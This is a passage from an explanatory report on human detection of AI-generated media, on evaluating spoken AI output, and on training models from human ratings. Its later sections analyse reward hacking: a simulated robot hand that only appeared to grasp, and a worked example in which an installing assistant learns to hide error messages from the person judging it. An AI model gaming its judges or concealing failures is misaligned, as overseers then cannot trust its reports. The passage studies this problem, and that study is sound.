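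Each session mixed these clips with others from two collections of older deepfakes, in which software had swapped or animated a face in existing footage. The table gives sensitivity and criterion for each collection, calculated from the published percentages.

| Collection | Fakes caught | Real clips recognised | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 (fully generated) | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
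| CelebDF++ (altered faces) | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| DeepSpeak v2 (altered faces and lips) | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.13 | 0.04 |

Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and called 24% of the real clips fake. If they had seen no difference between the two, they would have caught about 24% of the fakes, so they caught more than twice as many as that. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% barely above chance, but 50% is the wrong comparison for a score on fakes alone. Someone with a *d′* of 0.77 would pick the fake out of a real–fake pair about 71% of the time.

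The positive criterion means that viewers leaned towards answering "real" for the DF26 clips. They didn't know which collection a clip came from, so they can't have chosen to trust this one more, and they called about a quarter of the real clips fake in all three collections. Signal detection theory measures the criterion from the midpoint between the bell curves for real and fake clips. As fakes become more convincing, their curve moves closer to the curve for real clips and the midpoint moves with it, so a cut-off that stays in the same place now counts as a lean towards "real". People who judge new fakes by the standard that worked for old ones will therefore miss more of them, even if they are no more trusting than before.

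### Generators and starting pictures

Detection rates varied widely between generators. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 made from a real opening frame. They called real clips fake at about the same rate, so they apparently could not tell these LTX clips from real ones.

The generators that people like best are not necessarily the most convincing. Of the seven, Grok Imagine had the highest score in a public ranking of silent videos, yet viewers recognized its clips as AI-generated most often. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest score, and viewers recognized fewer than half of its clips. Voters may prefer a polished look that makes a video seem less like ordinary footage, although seven generators are too few to establish this.

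Fake videos seem harder to catch when they start from a real picture. Three of the generators made clips both from text alone and from text plus a real opening frame. Viewers caught 47% of the text-only clips and 35% of those with a real opening frame. LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.2 accounted for the difference, while HunyuanVideo's two rates were similar. The opening frame gives the generator a real face, room and lighting, and in a five-second clip there is little time for them to degrade.

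An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. The viewers recognized 79% of the clips made from a still image as generated, but only 43% of those made from text alone. The researchers used Veo 3 for the text-only clips and LTX Video for the image-based ones, so the gap may reflect the quality of the generators. They also used only six clips of each kind. DF26 is better evidence on this point because it used the same generators for both methods.

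Viewers in the earlier experiment were right 60% of the time. They answered "AI" for 57% of the fakes and 36% of the real clips, slightly less than half of all clips, so the figures don't support the general bias towards assuming that clips were AI-generated that Sarfraz and colleagues report. Viewers were suspicious mainly of natural scenery, where they recognised only about 48% of the real footage as real.

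### Confidence and sharing

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how well 973 American adults could tell real videos from generated ones, how far they trusted their own judgment, and how they decided whether to share the videos. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They judged 62.5% of the clips correctly. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was 0.66, and their response bias (*c*) was close to zero.

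On average, participants judged their own accuracy well. Before the test, they predicted that they would get 61.9% right, and their average certainty about individual clips was 63.7%. But when they estimated their rank among 100 American adults, they placed themselves 12.8 percentile points too high on average. Xue and colleagues compared these estimates with ranks among the participants rather than among American adults, so some of that confidence was justified if people who take online studies are better than the general public at spotting AI video.

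Luck probably explains most of the gap that makes the lowest-scoring quarter of participants seem much more overconfident. They got 45% right after predicting 59%. By the same calculation as for Lancaster University's speech quiz, luck could account for about 70% of the variance in scores. On that estimate, people who scored 45% would average about 57% on a new set of clips, close to their prediction. The top quarter, who scored 82% after predicting 64%, would fall to about 68%.

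Participants whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more likely to call clips human-made and said they were more willing to share them. When people thought a clip was AI-generated, however, excess certainty went with less willingness to share. It is more plausible that confident people act on their verdicts, whether right or wrong, than that some people choose high numbers on every scale, because the latter would not predict less willingness to share. The evidence is only correlational, and people may share differently when nobody has just asked them whether a clip is real.

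Generated video can also make people doubt real footage. In *Seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, some participants watched clearly labelled AI videos before human-made ones. They reported more doubt about the later videos, and less confidence in their judgments, than participants who saw only human-made videos. Asking about authenticity may also raise doubts. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some people who had watched an unaltered video said yes when asked whether it was digitally altered.

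### Why tests with still pictures disagree

Results vary even more in tests with still pictures. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with a total of 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, and people did better on real faces than on fakes. The studies differed so much that this average is a poor prediction for any particular set of pictures.

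Participants in one recent test were far more accurate, judging 85.2% of portraits correctly. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 adults online between August 2025 and January 2026. Each person judged 20 portraits one at a time. Half were real photographs, and ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made the rest by recreating photographs from the same collection. A reanalysis, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants recognised 85.7% of the real portraits and 84.7% of the AI ones, which gives a *d′* of 2.09 and a *c* close to zero.

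*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that participants were right only 54% of the time when shown deliberately difficult pictures from the generator Midjourney. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report on a Microsoft quiz with a broader mix of pictures, in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference.

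Kim and Kim's participants also had an easier task. They practised on four portraits with feedback, and all the fakes came from two generators that seem to have had a recognisable style. A painting-like look and texture were among the cues participants cited most often. Among those using phones, people who cited texture scored four percentage points higher than others, after adjustment for age, sex and other cues. Someone who has learned the generators' style can use it throughout a test of 20 portraits, but it will help less with pictures from many generators. People may also be getting better at spotting AI pictures as they see more of them, but testing that would mean showing the same pictures to new participants some years apart.

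Accuracy also fell with age, from 88.5% for participants in their twenties to 65.9% for those in their sixties. It was 3.65 points lower on phones than on computers, and it declined more steeply with age on phones. Small screens may hide flaws in texture, but participants chose their own devices, so phone users may have differed from computer users in other ways.

Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) reports that people who are good at telling similar objects apart are also better at spotting AI faces. This general skill with objects may matter more than skill with faces.

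### Specialists, with and without a warning

Many radiologists don't notice synthetic X-rays unless somebody warns them. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues with 17 radiologists from six countries. The radiologists first diagnosed 154 X-rays and rated their quality, without knowing that ChatGPT had made half of them. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven said that some of the images were AI-generated.

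Before being warned that some X-rays were fake, seven of 17 radiologists identified AI-generated images among those they were shown. This is the source of the widely reported figure of 41%, which is a share of radiologists, not of images. The other ten each examined 77 synthetic X-rays without identifying any as AI-generated. After the warning, the group judged 75% of the images correctly, according to the study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. They correctly judged 70% of a second set, whose fakes came from a specialised chest X-ray generator.

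A later test used newer generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to label each of 1,600 chest X-rays as real or synthetic. The radiologists correctly identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and 92.4% of the real ones.

The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study were about as good at telling synthetic images from real ones as those in Tordjman and colleagues' study, despite the gap between 45.0% and 75%. Wang and colleagues' readers had a *d′* of 1.31, while 75% accuracy corresponds to a *d′* of 1.35 if readers lean neither way. They missed more fakes mainly because they were very reluctant to answer "synthetic" (*c* was 0.78). This caution hurt their scores because 80% of the test images were synthetic, which nobody had told them. Caution makes more sense in a hospital,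 where nearly all X-rays are presumably real, but even these readers would wrongly flag about 76 of every 1,000 real X-rays.

Fake X-rays, like fake videos, were harder to catch when the generator started from a real image. The radiologists identified 56.1% of the synthetic X-rays made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those made by altering a healthy person's real X-ray to show a disease. They also agreed with each other less about the altered X-rays, with a kappa of 0.13 compared with 0.31 for the text-only ones.

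Radiologists were much better at spotting altered X-rays when they had a real one for comparison. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the altered X-rays they had missed a second time, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 82% of pairs. The simple signal detection model would predict only about two-thirds, because the missed images were the most convincing. Seeing the images again may have helped, and so may pairing X-rays of the same disease, as pairing similar songs seemed to help listeners. However, individual radiologists' results ranged from about 61% to 98%, and a hospital seldom has a matching real X-ray.

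Experience made little difference in the two studies that examined it. In Tordjman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was unrelated to years in the job, although specialists in bones and muscles did better than other radiologists. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* tested 32 gastroenterologists on labelling pictures as real, altered or synthetic. Residents were right 62.3% of the time and senior doctors 59.8%, compared with 33% for guessing. The method used to produce the fakes mattered far more. The doctors recognised every image from an older type of generator but only 22.7% of those from a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators. However, the test included only four pictures of each kind.

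None of these experiments tested people without medical training on the same pictures, so they can't show whether specialists do better than the public. Medical training teaches people to recognise disease, and a synthetic X-ray can show an ordinary disease convincingly. Experience with faked pictures might be more relevant, but the evidence is also indirect. In *Generative AI literacy training improves intelligence analysts' discrimination* (2026), 32 analysts correctly judged 72% of real and AI-generated images before the training. That is higher than the score in the Microsoft quiz and lower than in the portrait test, but both of those used different pictures.

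### Comparing speech, video, pictures and text

Researchers often compare media using *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 56 papers.

| Medium | Results combined | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% |
| Images | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% |
| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% |

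The intervals are too wide to rank the media by how easily people detect fakes in them. The average is highest for audio and lowest for text, but the interval for audio contains the averages for all the other media. The gap between audio and text, the largest at ten points, has a margin of error of roughly 27 points, so people could be anywhere from 17 points worse to 37 points better at detecting fakes in audio than in text.

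The intervals are wide mainly because results differ between studies, so adding participants to each study would hardly narrow them. The studies also used different generators and tasks, and the literature search ended in October 2024, before the current generators appeared. The interval for all media together runs from 48.87% to 62.10%. It includes both 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and 60%, so the results don't show that people were guessing, although the paper's title implies they were.

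Testing several media in one project removes some of these differences. In *As Good As A Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) asked 1,276 people to judge items in surveys that resembled a social media feed. Accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. The gaps are small, and each medium had its own material, so they don't show that pictures are inherently harder to judge than sound. Cooke and colleagues first posted their results in March 2024, so their fakes also came from older generators than those in the recent video tests.

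Across all media, participants recognised 64.6% of authentic items and 38.8% of items with synthetic content. They called authentic items synthetic almost as often (35.4%). The table compares these results with those of more recent studies.

| Study and material | Fakes caught | Real items recognised | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim, portraits | 84.7% | 85.7% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| Wang and colleagues, X-rays | 45.0% | 92.4% | 1.31 | 0.78 |
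| Müller and Choong, speech | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Shykula and colleagues, DF26 video | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Xue and colleagues, video | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 57% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Cooke and colleagues, mixed media | 38.8% | 64.6% | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Accuracy can vary much more between tests of the same medium than between Diel and colleagues' averages for different media. Portraits have the highest accuracy in the table, but people judging the difficult Midjourney pictures did little better than guess. Accuracy for speech is only slightly above the best video result, and changing the generators could easily reverse their order. The studies also show no consistent leaning towards "real" or "fake", although no group of viewers in the table leaned towards "fake".

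### Whether sound helps

Adding sound to a video seems to make people slightly better at telling whether it is real. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, the same thirty clips appeared with sound in one survey and without it in another. People were right 55.9% of the time with sound and 50.7% without. Sound helped even when the speech was in a foreign language, so people were probably using the voice or its match with the lips as well as the words.

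Real audio may make synthetic video more believable. Participants correctly judged 43.4% of clips that combined synthetic video with real audio, and 49.0% of clips in which both were synthetic, where viewers could notice flaws in either the picture or the sound.

The recent video tests described above were silent, so they don't show how much sound would help with current generators. In *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people judged clips of activities such as tapping, brushing and cutting, with sound where a clip had any. They were right 87.5% of the time, but no group judged the same clips in silence. That accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the F1 score of about 70% that the paper reports for the same people. (F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of "fake" answers that were correct.) With equal numbers of real and fake clips, which the paper describes,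 87.5% accuracy would require an F1 of at least 86%, so either one of the scores is wrong or the mix was not equal.

### Still and moving pictures

A flaw in a video may last only a moment, whereas a still picture shows all its flaws at once. *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* presents about 4,300 notes on visible signs of fakery in 3,300 generated videos, each marking where on the screen a sign appears and when it starts and ends. The average is about 1.3 signs per video, so a viewer watching the speaker's face may miss the one moment when a hand changes shape.

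Asking more people doesn't solve this problem. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, ten online workers judged each of 96 real or manipulated videos. They rarely flagged real videos as manipulated but missed many manipulated ones, and pooling their answers could not catch the fakes that most of them had missed. They were even less reliable at identifying whether the manipulation was in the sound, the picture or both.

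Viewers usually look only briefly. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each of the difficult Midjourney pictures. In the DF26 test, the median time from pressing play was 6.5 seconds for right answers and 8.7 seconds for wrong ones, so the typical viewer answered before a second viewing ended, although ten replays were available.

Wrong answers took longer, but this doesn't mean that looking longer makes people less accurate. Viewers can stop as soon as they spot an obvious flaw, so they spend longer on convincing fakes, which they are also more likely to misjudge. Kim and Kim's results fit this explanation, since people correctly identified AI portraits faster than real ones. Research cited in *As Good as a Coin Toss* found that brief viewing and divided attention make people worse at detecting fake video, and both are common when people scroll through a feed.

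The effect of pausing is unclear. Xue and colleagues played their clips in a loop and disabled the controls, while Sarfraz and colleagues allowed unlimited replays. Neither team compared viewers who could pause with viewers who couldn't. Pausing lets a viewer count fingers or inspect skin, but it hides errors of movement. Stepping through the frames would reveal both kinds of error, but it would be slow, since a five-second clip at 25 frames a second has 125 frames. If the clip might have been generated from a real photograph, the last frames are the best place to begin, because the video has had the most time to drift from the photograph.

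## Checking what a spoken or visual output says and does

An AI system whose voice is indistinguishable from a person's may still read out the wrong appointment time or give dangerous advice. To catch such errors, a judge has to follow the words and know what the system did. Both are harder when the judge has only a recording or a video.

### The same answer, heard and read

Few experiments have given people the same AI answers in speech and in writing and compared how many errors they caught. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) is one of the most direct comparisons. A program answered factual questions that people had typed into Google, and half of its answers were correct. Each participant accepted or rejected 40 answers, gaining 15 cents for accepting a correct one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.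 Each version of the test had 75 participants. In most versions, the program also stated its confidence and gave evidence from Wikipedia. The table shows how often people made the right decision.

| What came with the answer | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | – |
| The program's confidence | 68.1% | – |
| Its confidence and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Its confidence and a whole passage of evidence | 70.4% | 77.6% |

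Listeners did as well as readers when the spoken response gave one sentence of evidence and lasted about 15 seconds, but seven points worse when it gave a whole passage and lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Nearly 65% of listeners found the longer responses too long, while over 85% of readers thought the same responses were the right length. Length was not the only problem, since listeners were right only 71.3% of the time with a summary that was as short as the single sentence but contained more facts.

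Listeners and readers accept wrong answers at similar rates when each group gets the format that suits it. Listeners given one sentence accepted 34% of the wrong answers, and readers given the whole passage accepted 30%. Sometimes the evidence misled them. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the program answered 30 and quoted a sentence about 30 teams in two leagues, "with 15 teams in each league". Many participants accepted the answer.

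More than 90% of listeners rated the voice good or excellent, so unclear speech is unlikely to explain the results. But the answers were short, and participants couldn't look anything up. Many listeners asked for a voice that sounded less sure when the answer was less certain.

A confident tone of voice may well make listeners less likely to notice an AI's errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read an AI model's reasoning and looked for flaws. Confident wording lowered the odds of noticing an error by about 40%, but people's stated trust hardly changed. The experiment used written text, so it is only indirect evidence about speech. If a confident voice has the same effect, asking listeners how much they trust an assistant would not reveal it.

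Research on memory fits González and colleagues' results. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) cites a finding that people remember more of a short paragraph when they hear it, but more of a long passage when they read it. In some studies, people found speech more trustworthy than text, but participants in another rated a text-only news site as more credible than an audio-only one.

Many blind people cannot glance at a written version of a spoken answer. To check it, they may have to ask a sighted person or try a second app, and by then the answer has finished playing. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites research on blind and low-vision users of a recognition tool. Once they had accepted an answer, they felt nearly as sure of it when it was wrong as when it was right.

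Slower playback may help people who check a speech recogniser's output by ear. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tested slowing the audio only where the recogniser's confidence was low, which added 7% to the total time, compared with about 20% for slowing everything. At normal speed, 94% of participants said errors were easy to identify. Such ratings are weak evidence of how many errors people catch, though, because González and colleagues' participants rated most kinds of explanation as about equally helpful even when their accuracy differed.

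### Reading a transcript instead

Listening is slow, so testers often check a transcript instead. The transcript comes from a speech recogniser or from the voice model itself, and a person or an automated judge compares it with a list of requirements. This works well for catching a wrong date or a dangerous instruction, if the transcript is accurate.

An ordinary transcript leaves out tone, timing, the speaker's identity and background sound, so a reader can't tell, for example, that an assistant ignored a smoke alarm.

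*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough measure of how much is lost when a transcript replaces the audio. The benchmark contains 452 recorded conversations, and some of its tasks depend on sound. For example, an assistant might hear heavy rain early in a conversation and need to take it into account when the user later asks what to wear. On 67 tasks that involved such sounds or interruptions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 33 with the audio and 23 with transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 29 to 22, while a smaller Gemini model passed 21 either way. GPT-5 passed 24 from transcripts alone, so transcripts sometimes contain clues to the missing sounds. These results concern AI models, but a human reviewer with the same transcripts would lack the same information.

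A transcript can also contain more than a listener would hear. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses scripted scenes in which an assistant deals with two or three people. In some, an important fact comes up only in background speech. Three paid listeners caught 98.5% of these facts when the background speech was eight decibels louder than the main conversation, but only 15.5% when it was eight decibels quieter. A judge who read the script would find all of these facts, and might blame an assistant for missing one that most listeners would also have missed.

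### How voice-model developers test spoken output

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes safety tests for two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. For one set of tests, OpenAI transcribes recordings from users who agreed to share them, generates the model's response and scores it for safety. For another, it writes prompts based on its safety policies and converts them to speech. OpenAI doesn't say whether the graders hear the responses or only read them.

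This matters most for categories such as emotional reliance, where a warm or pleading voice could encourage dependence even if the words were harmless. On the real recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 in that category and the older voice model scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. The new model scored higher in most other categories. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that the older models had handled badly, so a new model that was no safer overall but failed in different places could also have scored higher.

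OpenAI examines sound more directly through *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They covered childlike voices, impersonation, identifying speakers and altered audio. OpenAI describes the resulting safeguards as robust but publishes no scores for this work.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card, mentions safety evaluations by specialist teams without describing how they listened or what they scored. The six policies it lists all concern content, such as hate speech and dangerous instructions. The card also reports a score of 36.1% for "audio output" on Audio MultiChallenge, but this doesn't measure how the model speaks, because the benchmark's automated judge reads only the words.

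Some faults in speech would not appear in a transcript. According to Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, the voice in its live translation system may shift after a long pause, change gender, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. A listener could then attribute a correctly translated sentence to the wrong person.

A model's spoken answers need to be tested separately from its written ones, even if only the words matter. Gosai and colleagues ran several models in both modes. The models passed an average of 19.4% of tasks when they wrote their answers and 16.8% when they spoke them. The judge read text in both cases, so the words themselves must have been worse in the spoken answers, and any faults in the voice would be additional.

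### Human checks on voice-agent benchmarks

Researchers usually test an automated judge by asking people to grade some of the same responses. In one *MSI-Bench* scene, a parent orders a birthday present and asks the assistant to keep it secret from their daughter, who later asks about the parcel. The judge reads a transcript and decides whether the response meets each criterion, such as keeping the secret. Xiong and colleagues had 11 people make 869 of these pass-or-fail decisions. They agreed with the judge 82.6% of the time (a kappa of 0.63) and with one another 79.3% of the time (0.56).

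However, the annotators could see the judge's written evidence, which may have influenced them. Suppose that, working alone, people would agree with the judge on 70% of criteria, and with each other on 70%. Now suppose that each person accepts the judge's view without question on a random 40% of criteria. Agreement with the judge rises to 82%, because

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82

Agreement between two people rises only to about 75%, because they mostly defer on different criteria. If they deferred on the same criteria, it would also reach 82%. So deference alone could make people agree more with the judge than with each other, as they did in this study.

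An accurate judge could produce the same pattern, since people who make independent errors agree more often with such a judge than with each other. The evidence may also have pointed annotators to details they had overlooked. Hiding the evidence from half the annotators would show how much it influenced their answers.

*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested what voice agents say after a caller interrupts them. If the caller only says "mm-hm", for example, the agent should continue from where it stopped. Annotators read an AI-written summary of the conversation and heard its last two rounds. One group chose which of two responses better advanced the task, and another checked whether a single response recovered properly from the interruption. The table compares the human checks for all three benchmarks.

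| Benchmark | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and the main judge | What people worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI-Bench | 0.56 | 0.63 | Criteria and the judge's written evidence |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Not reported | 0.87 | Criteria written by people |
| IHBench, advancing the task | 0.43 | 0.51 | AI-written summary and recent audio |
| IHBench, recovering properly | 0.40 | 0.41 | AI-written summary and recent audio |

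The 0.87 doesn't show that Audio MultiChallenge has a better judge, because its criteria are narrow and leave little room for opinion, such as whether a response avoids mentioning leather products. Deciding which of two responses better advances an insurance claim takes more judgment. Without a kappa between people for Audio MultiChallenge, we also can't tell how close its judge comes to human consistency.

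IHBench's low kappas matter less for ranking systems than for judging single responses. Annotators and the judge ranked five models in the same order for recovery, and their rankings for advancing the task differed only in the order of two neighbouring models. Errors on single items largely cancel out when scores are averaged, as they do in listening tests.

Tang and colleagues also gave the judge the same summaries the annotators had read, and its verdicts stayed close to those it gave with the full conversation. That makes it less likely that the judge's extra context explains the results. But if the summaries left out something that only a person would have considered important, this check would not reveal it.

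Kappa also can't reveal faults that neither the judge nor the annotators assessed. Tang and colleagues score only the words of a response, so an agent that waits five seconds after an "mm-hm" and then continues correctly would pass. Gosai and colleagues call the lack of direct audio evaluation a key limitation of their benchmark.

### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

A system that learns from human judgments can also learn to exploit what the judges can't see. A well-known example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which reports joint work with DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in which a simulated robot came closer to its goal, and the robot trained on a reward model built from their choices. About 900 choices, made by one person in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

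The same method failed when the researchers tried to teach a robot to grasp an object. The judges rewarded what looked like a grasp, so the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding it.

The judges made this mistake because a flat image from a single camera gave them too little information about depth, not because they were inattentive. Even a large group of careful judges could have made the same mistake with that video. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people estimate depth. A second camera would presumably have helped too.

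### When feedback comes from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the judge sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses between two outcomes according to how good each seems. Ordinary feedback training wrongly assumes that the judge saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it finds the behaviour that looks best to the judge, which may not be the best behaviour.

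One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. The judge reads a log of what happened, but the assistant can hide error messages. The following numbers are invented to show how the problem arises. A successful installation is worth 6 points, doing nothing is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −7, because the user doesn't know anything is wrong. An installation succeeds half the time.

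When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it did nothing. An empty log therefore seems worth 0.2 × (−7) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.4 points.

| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1.4 |

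Showing errors is the best choice, but training on the judge's verdicts would teach the assistant to hide them. A more suspicious judge could prevent this, but in this example the judge would have to think that at least 71% of empty logs meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which what happened completely determines what the judge sees. For any behaviour,

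apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training finds a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is actually worse. Then the judge must overestimate it more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. Neither requires the system to intend to deceive anyone. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model.

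Hiding the errors and the robot's false grasp are both deceptive inflation. Overjustification happens when a judge is too suspicious. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally produces no message, so a distrustful judge assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to produce a long log proving it did the work, though the judge would rather not read it. A voice assistant might similarly learn to read every step aloud to a suspicious caller.

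Knowing exactly what the judge can see doesn't always solve the problem. If a log shows a successful installation but not whether the assistant was set to hide errors, the judge's choices reveal only an average value for the two possibilities. A training program could still treat hiding errors as harmless. Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with simulated judges. Ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the judge's limited view produced it in three tests, one of them by luck.

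A transcript also omits information, such as tone of voice. If a judge reads only the words, a kind voice and a sneering one get the same score, so training favours neither unless sneering somehow helps the system score better on the words.

Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap feedback from partial views with more expensive feedback from full ones. For a voice assistant, that could mean scoring most conversations from transcripts and having people listen to a sample in full. A listener who hears an assistant confirm an order can't tell whether it ordered the right thing, but a program can check some actions directly. In *MSI-Bench*, a program compares the commands an assistant issues, such as placing an order, with the correct ones. The best model got every command right in only 58.8% of the English cases that required commands.

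## Training models on human ratings of sound and image

Human judges make errors even when they can hear and see everything relevant. A generator trained on their choices can learn some of those errors, and the reward model can introduce others.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two outputs' scores, *r*, determines the chance that a person prefers A to B:

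P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the gap from listeners' preferences. If 60 of 100 listeners prefer A, the estimated gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If 75 prefer A, it is ln(75/25), or about 1.10.

A reward model has to score clips that nobody has voted on, so it is a neural network that calculates *r* from the sound or picture itself. Engineers train it on pairs that people have already judged, using this loss:

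loss = −ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen clip leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the average is lowest when A leads by 0.41 points, because a wider gap would raise the total loss on the 40 votes more than it would lower the total on the 60.

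Direct preference optimization applies the same loss to the generator itself. A clip's score is β × ln(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability that the generator produces the clip, *p*₀ is the same probability for a frozen earlier copy, and β is a constant the engineers choose. Training makes chosen clips more probable than in the frozen copy, and rejected clips less probable.

### What random errors cost

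Suppose 60% of listeners truly prefer A, but 30% of votes flip at random because people misclick, get tired or mix up the clips. The share of votes for A becomes

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

A still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to four, and the estimated score gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16. If a share *q* of votes goes to A, the number of independent votes needed to detect the preference is roughly

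*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − 0.5))²

A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 190 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference, and about 1,220 votes for a 54–46 preference. At about 28 cents per judgment, the market rate for the *SpeechJudge* annotations, the cost rises from about $55 to $350.

The cost also rises when the difference is hard to hear. This table combines the same formula with the earlier one for paired choices.

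| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Picks the better clip | Votes needed | Votes needed if 30% also flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76% | 30 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 100 | 640 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 620 | 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 2,500 | 15,400 |

Each time the sensitivity halves, the number of votes roughly quadruples. Well below the just-noticeable difference, the votes are almost coin flips, and if listeners hear no difference at all, no number of votes will reveal which clip is better. (These figures are for one fixed comparison, such as an old voice against a new one. A reward model learns from many different pairs, so errors can also cancel out between similar pairs.)

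*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when training an automated judge to compare two Japanese versions of an English recording. Three native Japanese listeners judged each of 290 test comparisons. The automated judge matched them 82% of the time when they were unanimous, but matched the majority only 52% of the time when they split 2–1. Reinforcement learning raised agreement on the unanimous comparisons to 86% but left it at 52% on the split ones. If listeners in general are evenly divided about a pair, the majority among three depends on which three took part, so even a perfect judge would match it only half the time. But the automated judge may also have missed differences that some listeners heard, since the best version of the judge reached 57% on the split comparisons.

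### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

For their audit of automated judges, Huo and colleagues also asked 15 people to choose between clips that differed only in loudness. They preferred the clip that was six decibels louder 61% of the time, with each tie counted as half a preference. In a Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score difference of about 0.46 points.

Suppose listeners would prefer the better of two voices 55–45 at equal loudness, a lead of 0.20 points. If the worse voice plays six decibels louder, it gains 0.46 points and wins 56–44. With a hundred votes, either voice might win, but with ten thousand, the worse one almost certainly would. The exact size of the loudness effect is uncertain, because the 61% comes from only 12 pairs of clips and roughly 90 judgments.

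Varying loudness at random makes a comparison between two voices fair, because neither voice is louder on average. But a reward model trained on those comparisons can still learn that people choose louder clips, and a generator trained on that reward could then get a higher score by raising its volume. To prevent this, engineers need to equalise loudness both when people compare clips and when the reward model scores new ones.

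Biases that raters share matter more as generators improve. When two voices are so similar that listeners pick the better one only 53% of the time, a 61% preference for the louder clip will influence the votes much more than the difference in quality.

### SpeechJudge's reward models

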